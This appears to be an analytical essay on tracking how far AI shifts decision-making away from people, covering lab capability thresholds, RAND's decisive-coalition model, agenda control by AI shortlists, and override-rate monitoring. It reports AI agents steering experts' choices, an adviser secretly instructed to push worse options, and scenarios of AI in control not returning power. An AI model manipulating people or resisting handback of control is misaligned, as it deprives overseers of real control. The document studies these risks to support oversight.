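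Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss doesn't account for what models learn in reinforcement learning, and that a limit based on it would push companies to get more out of that stage instead.

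The more serious drawback is that a limit on loss alone could push companies toward reinforcement learning, a riskier method. A model trained to earn high scores may learn to please whoever grades it and neglect what the user wanted. Lorica, summarizing the reply, notes that companies might also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then jump ahead once the limit rose.

The objections are stronger against using perplexity as the only limit than against publishing it. Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements, which could include tests of finished models. Comparing companies would still be difficult, but a company's own trend is informative.

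In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to measure AI research more directly by reporting how much of it AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The first two measures come closer than perplexity or a replaced researcher to showing whether people still control the research.

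### When the warning would have come

Putting the dates together shows how the thresholds compare with the change they were meant to anticipate.

| Date | At Anthropic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Most surveyed technical staff can fully delegate at most a fifth of their work | |
| November 2025 | Company promises sabotage reports for models clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | |
| December 2025 | Job postings for juniors begin to fall sharply | |
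| January 2026 | Core technical teams discuss needing fewer juniors | |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 judged below the junior threshold; new policy drops that threshold | Break in OpenAI's pretraining loss |
| March 2026 | Agents' total hours pass employees' hours | |
| August 2026 | Interactive agents work six hours for each employee hour | |
| October 2026 | Company publishes its workforce study | |
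| November 2026 | | OpenAI publishes its loss data |

The March date includes agents that run on their own. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report gives May instead, but both months are after the company dropped the junior threshold.

No model ever officially crossed that threshold, but it still had some value as a warning. Anthropic promised the sabotage reports because it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and the promise came just before postings for juniors began to fall sharply. This informal warning therefore came at about the same time as the shift in who did the research.

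AI would almost certainly reach the current role threshold only after the shift in decision-making had happened. By August 2026, agents in the research organization were working 19 hours for each human hour, while the company's technical staff was still growing. Suppose AI does 19 of the 20 steps in a research project and a person does the last, choosing the next experiment. AI has not replaced the researcher, even if the researcher, like the loan officer, approves whatever it suggests.

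One could reply that Anthropic designed these thresholds to prevent catastrophes, not to track who does the work. If the company had to defend its models against the best-equipped governments as soon as agents wrote most of its code, it might spend heavily on security long before the danger justified it. A role threshold also depends on what AI could do, so in theory a company can test for it before handing over any work. In practice, Anthropic's employees give a new model harder problems as soon as they can use it, and the company struggled to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace one junior colleague.

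OpenAI's loss data would not have warned outsiders earlier than Anthropic's job advertisements. The break in the loss data came in February 2026, after Anthropic had begun advertising fewer junior jobs, and METR could calculate it only in November. The comparison is rough because the data come from different companies. Both companies had the relevant figures months before the public did.

An earlier threshold could use the share of research steps that AI completes without human review, or the share of agents' work that a person has checked. Anthropic already logs what its agents do, so it could probably estimate both. But Anthropic would still choose the threshold, test its own models against it and decide when to change it, as it did in February.

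## RAND's proposal to count who can decide

The AI companies' thresholds depend on whether a model could replace researchers, so they can't measure whether the researchers still choose the next experiment. In April 2026 RAND, a policy research nonprofit, published a formal model designed to track such changes in who decides. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) looks at which groups can settle a decision and how many members of those groups are people, instead of counting tasks or roles.

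The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to decide the outcome. It is minimal if it would lose that power without any one of its members. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any four members are a decisive coalition but not a minimal one, because three would be enough. Theorists used the idea well before anyone applied it to AI. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), for example, uses it to study how groups combine conflicting beliefs.

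Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows how widely a group shares the power to decide. The size of the minimal coalitions shows how few members can settle a decision, and their composition shows how many of those members are people.

### Replacing a committee one member at a time

Suppose a city has a five-member committee that awards building grants by majority vote. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The city then replaces the members with AI systems one at a time and gives each system a full vote.

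| AI members | People | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement lowers the count of human roles by one, while the number of all-human coalitions falls from 10 to 4, then 1, then 0. After two replacements, the three remaining people can still outvote the AI systems, but only if all three agree. After the third, the AI systems can decide everything by themselves, though people still hold 40 percent of the seats.

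The largest drop in all-human coalitions comes too early to be a useful warning. The first replacement eliminates six of them while people are still firmly in charge, but the third, which ends their control, eliminates only one. The last column shows the loss of control better because it stays at zero until then. Summarizing composition as the average number of people in a minimal coalition would give 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, which falls as evenly as the headcount.

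The table also assumes that the AI members vote independently, but two systems running on the same model may nearly always agree. Suppose two AI members always vote the same way, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The pair loses only when all three people oppose it, so it is on the winning side seven times out of eight.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, because AI gains the power to decide. They call it human disenfranchisement when people lose their part in decisions without any AI joining the group. If the city left routine grants to software and cut the committee from five people to three, two votes would be enough for a majority, so the minimal coalitions would have two members instead of the three in every row of the table.

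The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. One AI system that decided everything would fit this description, but so would a king, or a jury that has to be unanimous, because the twelve jurors together form the only minimal coalition. A committee of five people with ten minimal coalitions would still have ten if AI systems replaced all five. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless a monitor also looks at who is in them, and perhaps counts copies of one model as a single member.

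### A unanimous vote for the third-best option

The committee can also lose influence while all five people keep their seats. Suppose four projects compete for one grant. Three members rank them, from best to worst, as clinic, library, stadium, parking garage. The other two prefer the library to the clinic but otherwise agree. If the committee votes on all four projects, the clinic wins by three votes to two.

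Now suppose an AI system draws up a shortlist of two, the stadium and the parking garage. The committee votes unanimously for the stadium, although every member would have preferred either of the projects it left out.

Moon and Boudreaux use the term "agenda control" for cases where AI excludes options before people vote. A monitor that applies all three of their measures only to the final vote would miss it, because the committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three people each. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the routes, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded.

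The measures work again if the monitor treats shortlisting as a separate decision, in which the AI system is a decisive coalition with one member. But the monitor has to know that the system makes a shortlist, and the city has to keep a record of the projects it dropped. An auditor could then show the committee a random sample of the dropped projects and see how often the committee preferred one of them to the winner.

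*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes judging AI systems by criteria from social choice theory. One is non-imposition, which requires that every option can win if people's preferences favor it. The shortlist fails this test because no set of votes could have produced the clinic. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) models a process in which a society first agrees on which options are indefensible and rules them out. The operators of a power grid, for example, decide which actions its software may take without asking. People therefore control which options are available, though AI may still choose among them.

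Letting AI set the agenda can improve decisions, too. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as possible scams and explains its verdicts to security analysts. Analysts who used it were 77 percent more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. The agent's ordering of the emails was a significant reason for the efficiency gain. Bono works for Microsoft, but the result is plausible, since somebody has to decide what the analysts read first. Moving an email down the queue is also less drastic than deleting it, provided someone eventually reads it.

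### Decisions without a vote

Most workplace decisions have no voting rule, so someone has to infer the coalitions from who may approve or refuse what. If a loan needs both a passing score and the officer's approval, the officer and the software together are the only minimal coalition that can grant it, but either can refuse it alone. If the officer may overrule the score, the officer alone is decisive on paper, even after accepting every score for a year. European law faces the same problem when human review is only a formality.

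Moon and Boudreaux say their measures apply to a wide variety of decisions. That is true of formal power, and the measures should work best in parliaments, courts and boards, where written rules specify who has to agree. They are less useful in an office where the rules haven't changed but people have stopped using their authority. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track the fraction of corporate decisions made mainly by AI. That measure would cover such an office, but someone would have to judge whether each decision was made mainly by AI.

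In the interview, Boudreaux suggests more practical signs to track: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. The trend matters more than any single figure, because each decision to delegate may be reasonable on its own.

### What an override rate can hide

Suppose software gives the wrong recommendation on 50 of 1,000 loan files. A careful officer corrects 40 of the mistakes and overrides nothing else. A careless officer overrides 40 files at random, which on average include two of the mistakes. Both have an override rate of 4 percent, but the careful officer lets 10 wrong decisions through, while the careless one lets 48 through and adds 38 new ones.

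The trend can also mislead. If better software made only 10 mistakes and the careful officer caught 8, the override rate would fall to 0.8 percent, even though the officer was as attentive as before.

Planting errors would distinguish the two officers only where a recommendation is clearly right or wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found a way to measure AI's influence on judgment calls. They gave data about an advisory program at an invented farming cooperative to 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each specialist worked with an AI coding agent and had to recommend either extending or ending the program.

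Before that, the analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor. They chose the agent's answer 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

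The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. That comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that the analysts still made the final decision while the agent influenced most of what led up to it.

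A count of coalitions would have shown no change, because one person had full authority over every analysis. Interviews might not have revealed much either, because more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

People who went along with the agent could still do good work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6 percent of the analyses that people did with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. A bank might reasonably accept some influence from software in exchange for far fewer mistakes.

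Ma and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals do a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. The sample is small, but the results show why an override rate needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

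User satisfaction can't fill that role. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people, some of whom got advice from an AI system secretly instructed to promote a worse option. Preferences for worse options rose by as much as 38 percentage points in financial decisions. Even so, at least three quarters of the participants called these advisers helpful.

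### Time, authority and who has the data

Time is easier to interpret, at least when there is too little of it. An officer who approves 240 loans in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and can't have read long applications carefully. Having enough time doesn't prove that the officer used it, and the example of the farm analysts shows that people can spend less time and do better work.

The range of AI's authority is harder to measure than a list of its tasks suggests. In a study of its coding agent, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This division of labor may be less safe than it sounds, because the farm analysts' choices about how to do the analysis largely predicted what they recommended. A record of AI's authority should therefore include choices of method.

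The same model may also advise many organizations at once. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that teams using one model with the same leanings could reach a false consensus. A bank can see how much its own officers rely on the model, but only the AI company can see how many other banks get the same advice.

| Measure | Data it needs | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | Voting rules, approval rights and every step that removes options | The organization, though parliaments and courts publish many of their rules |
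| Overrides | AI's recommendation and the final decision in each case, with planted errors or random leanings to interpret them | The organization, and sometimes its software vendor |
| Time | Cases per person and time spent on each | The employer |
| Range of authority | What AI may do without approval, and how widely organizations use the same model | The organization for its own systems, the AI company for wider use |
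| Reversibility | Results of working without AI | Nobody, until an organization tries it |

Most of these data are private, and the organizations that hold them have little reason to publish a figure suggesting that their staff approve everything.

### Audits, minimums and practice without AI

In June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits. AI developers already test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or increase biological risks, and an agency audit would assess how a model might affect human decision-making.

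An audit could randomly assign a model's leanings to measure how strongly it sways experts, or check whether the model's answers include the options it rejected. But one bank may use a model for advice while another lets the same model approve loans, so testing the model alone can't show who decides. The audit would also have to cover each important use, which requires each bank's cooperation.

For democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions. On the five-member committee, a rule that AI members must never be able to win by themselves would allow two of them, and the three people would have to be unanimous to outvote them. A stricter rule, that people must be able to win even when one of them disagrees, would allow only one AI member, but AI could still write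 the shortlist under either rule.

*When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary published in The Washington Stand, a Christian advocacy group's news site, calls on the US standards agency NIST to turn such minimums into enforceable thresholds, and says RAND specifically recommended this. RAND suggested only that bodies such as NIST could include the composition of coalitions when they measure AI risk.

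Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to test whether they could return decisions to people. Boudreaux gives three reasons this could become impossible: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. An organization can test for the last two problems while it is still in charge.

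Suppose a bank's software handles 2,000 applications a week, and each of its 20 officers can assess 25 a week by hand. If a regulator ordered the bank to switch off the software, the officers could assess 500 applications a week, or a quarter of the work. The bank could measure this by having the officers assess a sample of applications without the software once a year. It should also check the quality of their decisions, since officers who are out of practice might work quickly but decide badly.

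Two theoretical papers suggest testing early. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how skill declines when people delegate work and stop practicing. The model, calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, shows a critical threshold for the loss of human ability. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens to a community's shared knowledge. As the MIT Stone Center explains, that knowledge depends on individual learning, and very accurate AI gives each person less reason to learn. In this model, people can benefit from moderately accurate AI but can end up worse off when it is very accurate.

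Neither model can predict when a particular bank's officers will pass a tipping point, but the results suggest that the test becomes more necessary as the software improves. Bainbridge similarly thought the most reliable systems might need the most training. The bank should separately test officers hired since the software arrived, because the results of more experienced colleagues could hide the newer officers' lack of practice.
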